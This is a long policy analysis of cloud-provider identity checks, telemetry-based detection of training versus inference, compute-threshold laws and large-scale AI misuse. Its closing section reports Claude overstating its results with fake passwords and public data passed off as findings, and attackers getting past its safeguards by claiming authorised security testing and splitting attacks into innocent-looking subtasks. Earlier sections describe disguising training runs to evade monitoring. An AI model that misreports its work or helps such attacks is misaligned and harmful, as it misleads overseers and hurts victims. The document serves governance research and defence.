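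Several groups argued that a rule about foreigners would end up applying to everyone. CCIA said that providers would have to check both Americans and foreigners to tell them apart, and that Commerce's emergency authority did not let it regulate dealings between Americans. The draft supports the first point, because it required providers to make reasonable efforts to establish the true identity of anyone claiming to be a US person. In practice, the rule might have introduced a basic identity check for domestic customers, including those who only ran models. But the duties to keep records and monitor ownership would have ended once a provider had confirmed that an account was American.

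The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, warned in a comment (CDT, 2024) that providers would keep copies of Americans' passports to protect themselves in an audit. It wanted Commerce to require providers to destroy the copies promptly after checking them. It also argued that a driving licence could not prove that someone was a US person, because foreign visitors can obtain one. That argument overlooks the draft's definition of a US person, which included anyone located in the country. But location is easy to fake online, so the definition would not have made the provider's job much simpler.

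CDT thought it disproportionate to keep every foreign customer's payment details and access records for two years, and pointed out that a store of such data would attract hackers. The Consumer Choice Center added in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) that the checks would threaten free speech online.

The most serious legal objection concerned the AI reports. Under the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, the government generally needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to make a cloud company hand over customer records. CDT argued that Commerce could not replace that process with a standing duty to report names, payment details and IP addresses, and that its general emergency powers did not override a specific privacy statute. A former general counsel of the US intelligence director's office and a former security director at Google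 had made the same argument a few days earlier. The objection did not apply to the duty to identify customers and keep records, because the provider would hold that information itself. On this view, the part that covered inference was legally safer than the part about training.

CDT also criticised the definition of a dangerous model. It argued that models that could help write code were already widely available, so almost any large model had "potential capabilities" that someone "could" use for hacking. Commerce planned to narrow the definition later by publishing technical conditions, such as an amount of training computation, without further public comment. i2Coalition argued that this would be unlawful for conditions that determined companies' legal duties.

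Some critics preferred to keep the exemption and improve it. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, favoured abuse deterrence over identity checks, but wanted minimum standards, time for companies to make honest attempts to meet them, and a fair procedure before Commerce revoked an exemption (IST, 2024). CCIA pointed out that the draft set no deadline for a decision and allowed no appeal. It expected many companies to choose identity checks they considered useless over an exemption they might suddenly lose. Microsoft, which had publicly called for KYC rules for AI, asked Commerce to drop "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*).

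### What became of the proposal

Commerce expected to give companies about a year to comply after it issued a final rule. As of December 2026, it appears to have neither issued one nor formally withdrawn the draft. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's online catalogue of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a text collected in March 2025. The rule is therefore most likely pending but dormant.

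Revoking Biden's order removed the instruction behind both the training reports and the extra duties for foreign resellers, but left in place the 2021 instruction to identify foreign customers. Commerce could still finish the customer identification part of the draft rule, which would apply to foreigners running models on rented chips, but it would first have to respond to the 2024 comments.

In September 2024, Commerce separately proposed requiring quarterly reports from "covered U.S. persons", according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Another law firm's summary, Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, gives the same main thresholds for models and clusters as Biden's order, but a minimum connection speed of 300 gigabits per second instead of 100, which would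 have excluded some slower clusters. Companies would have reported their plans for the next six months, and Commerce would then have sent them further questions. These reports would have given the government some idea of the country's capacity for inference, but would not have identified the customers who used it. The proposal lost its basis when Biden's order was revoked, and no final version appears to have followed.

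### California's SB 1047

California's legislature considered a rule that would have covered American customers. SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, would have imposed duties on anyone operating a large computing cluster. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* defined a cluster by the same connection speed and capacity as Biden's order.

The duties would apply when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, according to the summary published by CalMatters. They would apply regardless of the customer's nationality. The operator would need written procedures for identifying such customers and assessing their intentions. It would also need the ability to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047*.

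An early version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), from about April 2024, came closer to covering inference. According to its official summary, operators would have had to assess whether a customer intended to use the cluster to "deploy" a covered model. A later text used "train" instead. Even the earlier wording applied only to customers buying enough computing power for a large training run, so it would have covered someone running a leading model on a huge scale but not someone running a smaller one on a few dozen chips.

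In a letter, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, raised privacy concerns about the identity checks and objected to expecting models to refuse harmful requests (EFF, 2024). It argued that a phishing email is harmful because of the web page or attachment it leads to, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably refuse to write such emails only by refusing to write any emails. The group made this point against the bill, but it could also be a reason to want to know who is sending the prompts.

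Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* lists it as defunct. Even if both SB 1047 and the proposed federal rule had become law, their main duties would not have applied to an American criminal renting fifty chips to run a scam. The federal rule exempted accounts owned by Americans, and fifty chips are far too few to train a model covered by the California bill.

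## What a cloud provider can tell about a workload, 2024

A criminal who rents fifty chips to run a scam can give the cloud company a false name, but the technical records of the chips' use are much harder to fake. In March 2024, Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider could probably use such records, without reading the customer's code or data, to distinguish large-scale training from large-scale inference and estimate how much computation a customer had used. They did not offer a way to find out what the customer was using a model for.

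### Four roles for providers

Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for providers in regulating AI. A securer protects models and data with guards, firewalls and software updates, which they thought would stop opportunistic thieves but not state-backed hackers. A record keeper stores information about customers and their use of chips, so that investigators can later trace an incident to someone. A verifier checks who its customers are and whether their work matches what they declared. An enforcer slows, refuses or cuts off service to customers who break the rules.

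All four roles could cover inference. The paper's examples of enforcement include refusing to run an unlicensed model and shutting down an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. But a provider cannot currently recognise a particular model on its chips without looking at the customer's code or data, so it could close an account but not enforce a ban on a model.

Heim and colleagues also limited their analysis to customers using enough computing for the most advanced AI, and left out the draft US rule's duty to identify every foreign customer. They suggested that regulators might later set thresholds for deployment based on its scale, the system's internet access and its ability to act with little supervision. A provider could estimate the scale from its own records but would probably have to ask the customer how closely the system is supervised.

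Verification is weakest when the cloud company and the AI developer are the same firm or close partners, because both gain from hiding a violation. The paper suggested outside inspections and whistleblower protections for such cases.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

A provider can estimate a customer's computation by multiplying the number of chips, the time in use, each chip's peak speed and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Heim and colleagues give the example of a customer with 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation:

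1. 60,000 chips running for 90 days make 129.6 million chip-hours.
2. An H100 has a listed peak of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 3.6 × 10^18 an hour.
3. At 34 percent utilisation, each chip-hour yields about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP.
4. The total is therefore about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

The paper presents this cluster as roughly what a developer would need to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in Biden's order. At the listed speed, reaching it would take about 57 days.

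The provider knows from its billing records how many chips the customer used and for how long, but it has to assume or measure their utilisation. If it assumes 100 percent, it gets a ceiling of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The ceiling doubles if the customer uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. To narrow the estimate, the provider can read each chip's built-in counters, measure its memory traffic, or track its power use.

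Even an exact total of chip-hours gives only an upper limit on the size of any single job. A customer could use 129.6 million chip-hours for one large training run, several small ones, or running a finished model for the public, and the bill would be the same. Heim and colleagues therefore treat the amount of computation and the type of work as separate questions.

### Why training is easier to recognise

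| Record | Do providers already collect it? | What they can infer | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips ordered and hours used | Yes, for billing | The largest job the customer could have run | Hardly |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the machines are working together | Yes, with some loss of efficiency |
| Activity of each chip's cores and memory | Some do | The type of work and how much of it there is | Yes, with some loss of efficiency |
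| Code, data and settings | No | Exactly what the job is | Providers do not normally see it |

A large training run already stands out for the size of its order, its steady load and its light internet traffic. Heim and colleagues also expected its machines, which need a very fast network to work together, to communicate in regular patterns.

A training run's power use also follows a regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that the chips draw a lot of power while they compute and less while they exchange results. They repeat this cycle about once a second. Because thousands of chips do it together, the whole building's power use rises and falls with them.

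Inference uses power less regularly than training because the software serving a model adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step. The load also follows demand, and the prompts and replies have to travel over the internet. A very large deployment would still stand out by its size, and Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably recognise one. A fifty-chip deployment is much harder to pick out because thousands of legitimate businesses have similar ones.

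### Splitting the work

A customer can also try to stay below a threshold by splitting a job among several accounts or providers. Heim and colleagues thought this would be difficult for training. They assumed each new generation of models needs about ten times the computation of the last. If regulators set the threshold just above what existing models used, a developer would have to split the next model's training among more than ten providers, and few companies have enough chips to take a share.

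*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a procedure for catching customers who disguise training runs. The provider first marks a job as possible training if its total computation, its speed or the bandwidth between its machines exceeds a set level. The suggested level for total computation is 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. The provider then adds up each customer's marked jobs, including those that ran one after another and those that ran in parallel while exchanging a lot of data. If the combined total or speed is too high, an inspector investigates. Seferis and Fist argue that a disguise can only add activity, because a customer cannot reduce the computation that training requires.

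Seferis and Fist did not test the procedure, which relies on providers knowing their customers and sharing customer identifiers with each other or a regulator. They write that providers already have to verify identities, but the US rule that would have required this for foreign customers never got beyond a draft.

They concede that the procedure would fail if the parts of a training run could work with almost no communication. Researchers have cut this communication about 500-fold, but only for models of up to a billion parameters on four servers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) warns that such methods could make splitting more common and training harder to detect.

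This failure is normal for inference, because copies of a model work independently. If someone runs a thousand copies through a hundred accounts, the accounts need not exchange any traffic, and each one looks like a small business. The total compute can also be small. Fifty H100s running for a year at 34 percent utilisation would use about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the lower level that Seferis and Fist suggest. The provider would need identity documents and ownership records to learn that one person controlled all the accounts and add up their use.

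### Tests with disguised training

In 2024 the evidence that cloud providers could recognise workloads was encouraging but limited. Heim and colleagues cited a classifier that identified which of ten AI model designs a job used with 95 percent accuracy. They warned that researchers had mostly run the jobs in such studies themselves, on a few types of hardware. Even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

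In 2026 researchers began testing the methods systematically against people trying to hide training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips report, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around a chip's power cables. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a power meter for a whole data centre. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a probe to check whether a chip was doing the work its operator had declared.

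| Test | Data | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings from one chip | 97% accuracy on ordinary work | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power use | At least 96% of undisguised training detected, with 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute periods detected, but at least 87% of day-long runs |
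| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one chip running a small model | At least 99.9% of training periods flagged | At least 99.9% flagged, but without the disguise that worked best in the two tests above it on single chips |

In that disguise, the customer trains with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and makes only brief updates between long stretches of real inference. Gargiulo and Kulp detected most of these cases by looking for the short dip in power when the chip updates the weights.

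The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent. The one that worked best against the simulated meter, varying the amount of work in each cycle, required 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result in small-scale training. Large runs may be harder to hide, since Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread over several chips. However, their largest machines had eight chips, and none of the four teams measured a real cluster of thousands of chips.

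Classifiers can also mistake other work, including inference, for training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labelled about 3 percent of their non-training samples as training. Kimpson also tested two classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp on new recordings. The version hardened against disguises labelled all the prompt processing, the first stage of answering a request, as training, so a cloud company that relied on it could report a customer for running a chatbot. The original version mislabelled only 2.4 percent of prompt processing, but it missed all the training that ran alongside inference on the same chip.

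Kimpson's own method learns what the permitted work looks like, so it needs no examples of training. An alarm therefore means only that the work is undeclared. The method also depends on honest recordings. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level hid the training that ran alongside inference. A cloud company with thousands of customers would struggle to collect trustworthy recordings of all their work.

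Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the underlying system. But customers who rent "bare metal" machines control all the software on them and might be able to forge the readings. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using the hardware to authenticate such reports. Readings from an outside probe would be harder to forge, but someone would have to install and guard the probe.

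Network traffic has received much less testing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes devices that would record samples of the data passing between AI servers, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes storing only coded fingerprints of the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes limiting outside traffic to a level high enough for inference but too low for large-scale training, though the company had not yet built the system or tested it against attackers. There appears to be no published test that separates training from inference by traffic alone.

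### When the classification is correct

All four tests aimed to detect training, with inference mostly serving as the harmless alternative. But even if a provider correctly classifies a job as ten thousand instances of a language model, those instances could be helping shoppers return shoes or persuading pensioners to transfer their savings. Both jobs could run the same model on the same chips, with the same power use and about the same volume of traffic. They would differ in their prompts and replies, which a company renting out chips normally cannot read.

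A provider's records might show a crude attack, such as a server probing thousands of other computers, but a scam message sent over an ordinary encrypted connection would be much harder to notice.

More detailed classification would help only a little. Rahman and Tajdari describe a system called WAVE that identifies families of inference work with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, but its measurements add 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time. Heim and colleagues hoped that "confidential computing", which uses protected areas of a chip, would eventually let customers prove which model they were running without revealing anything else. However, a fraudster could truthfully prove that they were running an approved model while using it to write scam messages.

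*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their designs converge. It also finds that researchers have not yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference computing. Measuring chips better would not fill that gap by itself, because the harm depends on what people do with a model's answers.

### Privacy and metadata

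Heim and colleagues argue that providers need only metadata, most of which they already collect, and could report a customer only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. They are answering the objection that cloud companies would be spying on their customers for the government. Rahman and Tajdari make a similar argument for their chip readings, which contain no model weights or training data.

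This is a fairly good answer for large training runs, because the customers are a small number of companies and European data protection law mainly protects individuals. But a provider that collected personal data for billing would need a legal basis to use it for enforcement, and governments can demand records that a company already holds. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

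Metadata can also reveal content if the measurements are detailed enough. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered the structure and weights of models from physical signals. Other researchers reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a model processed it. A record of chip-hours doesn't pose this risk, so a provider can protect privacy by measuring only in as much detail as it needs.

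A provider can use metadata to estimate how much computing a customer uses for inference, but to detect fraud someone would usually have to read the prompts and replies. Many of those prompts would come from private individuals, whom data protection law covers much more fully than it does the companies training large models.

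## Capability moves to inference while thresholds stay on training, 2024 to 2025

Lawmakers used the size of a training run as a rough guide to what a model could do. That guide became less reliable in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reproduces the chart OpenAI published with o1, which shows the model's scores on a difficult mathematics test. The scores rose when OpenAI gave the model more reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and when the finished model used more computation on each question.

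Giving earlier models more time to answer had not helped much. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that models learned through reinforcement learning to make better use of the extra time. A user can also use more computation by asking the same question many times and keeping the best answer. OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, could use 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest one, o1-mini.

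A developer could therefore stay below a legal threshold during training and make up some of the difference afterwards.

### How far inference can replace training

Ord describes a hypothetical developer that trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, below the thresholds in both EU and US rules, and then lets it use 10,000 times more computation on a task. In this example, the model performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP.

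Estimates of how much inference can replace training make this look possible. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation per request can replace about 100 times the training computation. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026) checks the rate against public test results. To score 70 percent on a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP had to write 1.6 million tokens (words or parts of words), about 14 times the 111,300 needed by models with ten times the training. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, so its figures do not quite agree. At these two rates, Ord's example would need between 3,000 and 16,000 times more inference, a range that includes the 10,000 Ord assumed.

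Pistillo and Villalobos expect most abilities to level off once extra inference has cut the training needed by a factor of 100. They make an exception for mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference might replace 1,000 to 10,000 times the training. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off in every period studied, and that models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens. Ord's example is therefore plausible for writing software or finding flaws in it, but doubtful for most other work.

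Ruiloba Portilla's data come mostly from science and mathematics tests, most companies do not disclose their training computation, and the analysis leaves out the method of asking a model repeatedly and keeping the best answer. The project was part of a fellowship at MIRI, a research institute that has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP and so has an interest in thresholds that work. But the result fits the earlier estimates. On most tests, newer models could use more tokens before their scores levelled off, which is a concern for supporters of thresholds.

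Ord's view softened during 2025. In an earlier version of *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) predicted that rapid growth in inference would "derail" regulation by training thresholds. By October, Ord predicted that it might "potentially undermine" them. Ord now argues for adjusting the thresholds. For example, regulators could keep 10^26 FLOP as the general limit and add a lower one, such as 10^24, for models whose developers have prepared them for heavy inference. Ord concedes that this would blur the clear line that makes a threshold useful.

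### The "inference gap"

*The Inference Gap*, a paper by Caparelli Piochi for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, makes the stronger claim that changes in how companies deploy models have "superseded" regulation centred on training. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from China that matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1. DeepSeek trained it with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold.

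R1 shows that a model below the threshold can perform like a leading one, but it is unclear how much of that performance came from inference. OpenAI has not published o1's training computation, and DeepSeek may have trained its model more efficiently.

Caparelli Piochi also argues that safety test results no longer describe the product if a developer tests a model with a small allowance of computation and customers later use a larger one. A model that reasons at length can outperform one 14 times its size running on standard settings. Auditing is also harder because some companies hide the model's reasoning, and the reasoning that others show does not always reflect what produced the answer.

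Under the proposed remedies, developers would declare the largest amount of reasoning a customer can request in a single call, run their safety tests at that level, and keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses for auditors to inspect. Caparelli Piochi suggests adding these duties to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For open-weight models, whose developers do not control how others run them, the declaration would only be a note in the model's documentation.

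These are reasonable improvements to testing, but they would do little about a customer who runs a model at large scale. A limit on each call does not restrict the number of calls, and Caparelli Piochi points out that an AI agent can make hundreds of calls for one task. None of the remedies would require the company to find out who is making the calls.

### Better answers or more instances

An operator with a fixed number of chips can get better answers by using more computation on each one, but it can then produce fewer of them. Ord calculates that if each answer takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model.

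Someone seeking information about chemical weapons may need only a few very good answers, which Ord warns more models could supply as inference improves, while someone trying to defraud thousands of people at once mainly needs more instances. KYC rules based on scale are relevant mostly to the fraudster, whose use of chips or tokens may be large enough for a provider to notice if it all runs through one account.

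The number of instances that a cluster can run is roughly:

instances = C ÷ (2 × N × r)

C is the computation the chips actually deliver, in FLOP per second, and r is the number of tokens each instance generates per second. N is the number of active parameters, the weights the model uses for each token. Many models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. R1, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. The 2 is there because the model performs about one multiplication and one addition with each active weight.

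Suppose that a developer trains a model like R1 in 60 days and then uses the same chips to run it:

1. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so a training run of 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP needs about 6.8 × 10^17 FLOP per second.
2. Chips usually work less efficiently when they write text than when they train, because they spend more of their time fetching weights from memory. At a third of the training rate, they deliver about 2.25 × 10^17 FLOP per second.
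3. An instance writing 50 tokens a second needs 2 × 37 billion × 50, or 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP per second.
4. Dividing the second figure by the third gives about 60,000 instances.

At the chip speed and utilisation that Heim and colleagues assumed in their training example, the cluster would have about 2,000 H100s. The 60 days, the one-third rate and the 50 tokens are also assumptions, and changing them would change the result a good deal.

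| Change to the worked case | Instances at once |
|---|---|
| No change | 60,000 |
| Chips run as efficiently as in training | 180,000 |
| Chips run at a tenth of the training rate | 18,000 |
| Each instance writes 10 tokens a second | 300,000 |
| The model has 5.1 billion active parameters | 440,000 |
| The cluster can train a 10^26 FLOP model in 60 days | 1.7 million |
| Each task takes 100 times more computation | 600 |
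| The operator rents only 50 H100s | 1,500 |

The figure of 1.7 million is in line with an estimate Ord cites from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei expected that the chips used to train a leading model could run "millions" of copies of it.

The formula leaves out prompt processing and the memory each conversation uses, so a real cluster might run fewer instances. But 50 tokens a second is much faster than people read, and if the model is writing to people who take minutes to reply, one instance can keep up many conversations.

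A training threshold is a particularly poor guide to this kind of scale. The model with 5.1 billion active parameters in the table is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Ruiloba Portilla uses an estimate of about 5 × 10^24 FLOP for its training, half the EU threshold. In theory, 50 H100s could run about 11,000 instances of it, compared with 1,500 of R1. Models that use fewer weights per token tend to need less computation to train and to run, so the same hardware can often run more copies of models that fall below a training threshold.

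### The laws that set training thresholds

After Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the main training thresholds in law were in Europe and, later, in two American states.

| Law | Threshold | Dates | Duties that reach deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents |
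| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Signed 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026 | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in yearly revenue, under the agreed amendments | Signed December 2025, with a planned start of 1 January 2027 | Report safety incidents within 72 hours |

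Article 51 of the European Union's *AI Act* presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and the law treats such a model as a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and must explain how it estimated the total, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Of the rules now in force, this one is the closest to the training-run reporting requirement that lapsed in the United States.

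Some inference counts towards the EU total. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists the generation of synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. The computation a developer uses to generate this data counts towards the new model's threshold, but the computation used to run the same model for paying customers does not.

The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), dates the duties on general-purpose models from August 2025 and enforcement from August 2026. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, an amending regulation that took effect in July 2026 delayed the rules for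 high-risk AI systems but left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). European regulators are therefore already looking at events after training, even though a model usually comes under the strictest rules because of the size of its training run.

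California's SB 53 became law exactly a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The largest developers must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of how they assess the risks of using their models internally. The law omits SB 1047's requirement that operators of computing clusters identify large customers.

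New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law. Under the agreed timetable, it was not yet in force in December 2026. Both state laws use training computation to determine which developers they cover, but most of their requirements concern safety plans, releases and incidents. Neither law recreates the federal duty to tell the government about a planned training run.

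*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU's rules, Biden's revoked order and Britain's voluntary approach all set their thresholds on training and attach no obligation to inference. This is correct about the thresholds, but some of the duties that follow extend to how a model is used. A developer that must report serious incidents has to respond to what happens when people use its model. Ord notes that the EU code of practice also requires developers to take inference computation into account when they assess a model, and Goemans and colleagues add that it calls for monitoring after release.

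These duties still fall on the model's developer. None of the three laws expressly requires the developer, or a cloud company running the model, to verify who its customers are. A developer might check identities to reduce a systemic risk under the EU rules, but the Act leaves that choice open. The duties normally do not apply to a model below the thresholds, such as R1, even if one customer runs 60,000 instances of it. The Commission can designate a smaller EU model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, but it would have to do so model by model.

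### Training thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) gave the fullest defence of these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, published shortly before OpenAI announced o1. They argued that training computation was the best available "initial filter" for finding the few models that deserved a closer look. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it. Because it rises with cost, a threshold based on it spares small firms. Reducing it to avoid regulation would usually make the model weaker.

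They wrote that regulators should use the training computation threshold to require notification and testing, then decide on safeguards from the results. They did not claim that the threshold measured danger. They also expected regulators to update thresholds as technology changed, and to rely more on other measures if training computation became a worse guide to risk.

Critics were already questioning compute thresholds in 2024. Ansari cites Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, who argued that the thresholds were short-sighted because they ignored improvements made at inference. Heim and Koessler replied that such criticism misunderstood the thresholds' purpose as a filter. A filter can miss some dangerous models and still be useful if regulators have other ways to find them.

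Inference scaling has weakened the defence of training thresholds most by making it unsafe to assume that a developer who cuts training computation must accept an equally weaker product. But Ruiloba Portilla's results support the basic argument, because the highest scores still required both heavy training and heavy inference. A training threshold remains useful for finding the most capable models. It is less useful for identifying every model capable of a particular harm, and Heim and Koessler never proposed it for that.

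In Europe, much of the political pressure has been to cover fewer models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass 10^25 FLOP. The Commission appears to have made no change since. A higher threshold would give the AI Office fewer models to examine but leave more models like R1 outside the rules.

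Pistillo and Villalobos would instead count some inference towards the threshold. Under their proposal, if each request to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP used about a thousand times the normal computation, regulators would treat it as a 10^26 FLOP model. They admit that this would be hard to enforce, since hundreds of models already exceeded 10^23 FLOP and regulators would need to know how people were using each one. The proposal also counts only computation per request and expressly excludes the total across users, so an operator could run a million ordinary instances without adding to the count.

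Heim and Koessler suggested combining training computation with a model's number of users. This would identify the most widely used models, but not the people using them.

Finding heavy users of inference is a job for the companies that serve them. Ansari argues that cloud companies could apply KYC to inference too, but would have to handle huge numbers of small requests, many sent by programs. Ord adds that more companies can supply inference than can host a large training run, so KYC rules would have to cover more providers to be effective. This is a serious problem for open-weight models, but matters less for a model that only its developer and a few cloud platforms offer.

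Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, list KYC for cloud companies, automated content checks and automated detection of unusual computing patterns as possible responses to the growth of inference. They acknowledge objections that KYC conflicts with privacy law, and they doubt that misuse would always require enough computation to stand out. They think the methods would work best together. For example, a provider might inspect a customer's records if a content warning coincided with a jump in computation, unless the activity fitted the legitimate purposes of a verified user. For that exception to apply, the provider would need to know who the user was and what their work involved.

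## Hacking, scams and radicalisation by many instances at once, 2025 to 2026

A few dozen chips can run thousands of instances of a model, which gives one person more simultaneous labour than most criminal groups could hire. Each instance can take a different target or give one victim its full attention. It can also work all night and share what it finds with the others. Since 2025, AI companies, security firms and academics have published enough cases and experiments to check which of these advantages attackers have used and how much they gained. Much of the evidence comes from companies describing misuse of their own products. These companies can read the attackers' prompts, but they choose which cases to publish, and they often can't see what happens in an operation after it leaves their platform.

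### Hacking many organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, government bodies and emergency services. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped the criminal break into networks and sorted the stolen files. It then used the victims' financial records to set ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000, and wrote each victim a note with its own figures and threats. The criminal had told Claude that the work was authorised security testing.

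Here one person did the work of a team, but still directed it closely. A campaign Anthropic detected a month later needed much less direction. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group backed by the Chinese state attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. The group's software split each attack into small tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The instances worked on several targets at once and kept records so that they could resume an attack days later. Most of the tasks looked legitimate on their own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms.

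Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and the person needed 5 to 20 minutes. At those ratios, one operator could supervise roughly 18 to 30 jobs at once.

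In practice the number was probably lower, because Claude often overstated its results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check its output. This checking takes up some of the time that automation saves, and it increases with the number of instances.

The group's sustained activity also eventually led to its detection. At its peak, the group sent several requests a second, far more than people typing prompts could manage. After detecting the attack, Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

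By 2026 much smaller groups were working in a similar way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a lone French-speaking activist attacked 42 political parties, media outlets, think tanks and software suppliers, and broke into at least 14. In another, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. The group's lead agent divided the work among many subagents and saved target lists and stolen passwords for later sessions. A third attacker found a method that worked against one AI company and repeated it, with small changes, against about 30 in four days.

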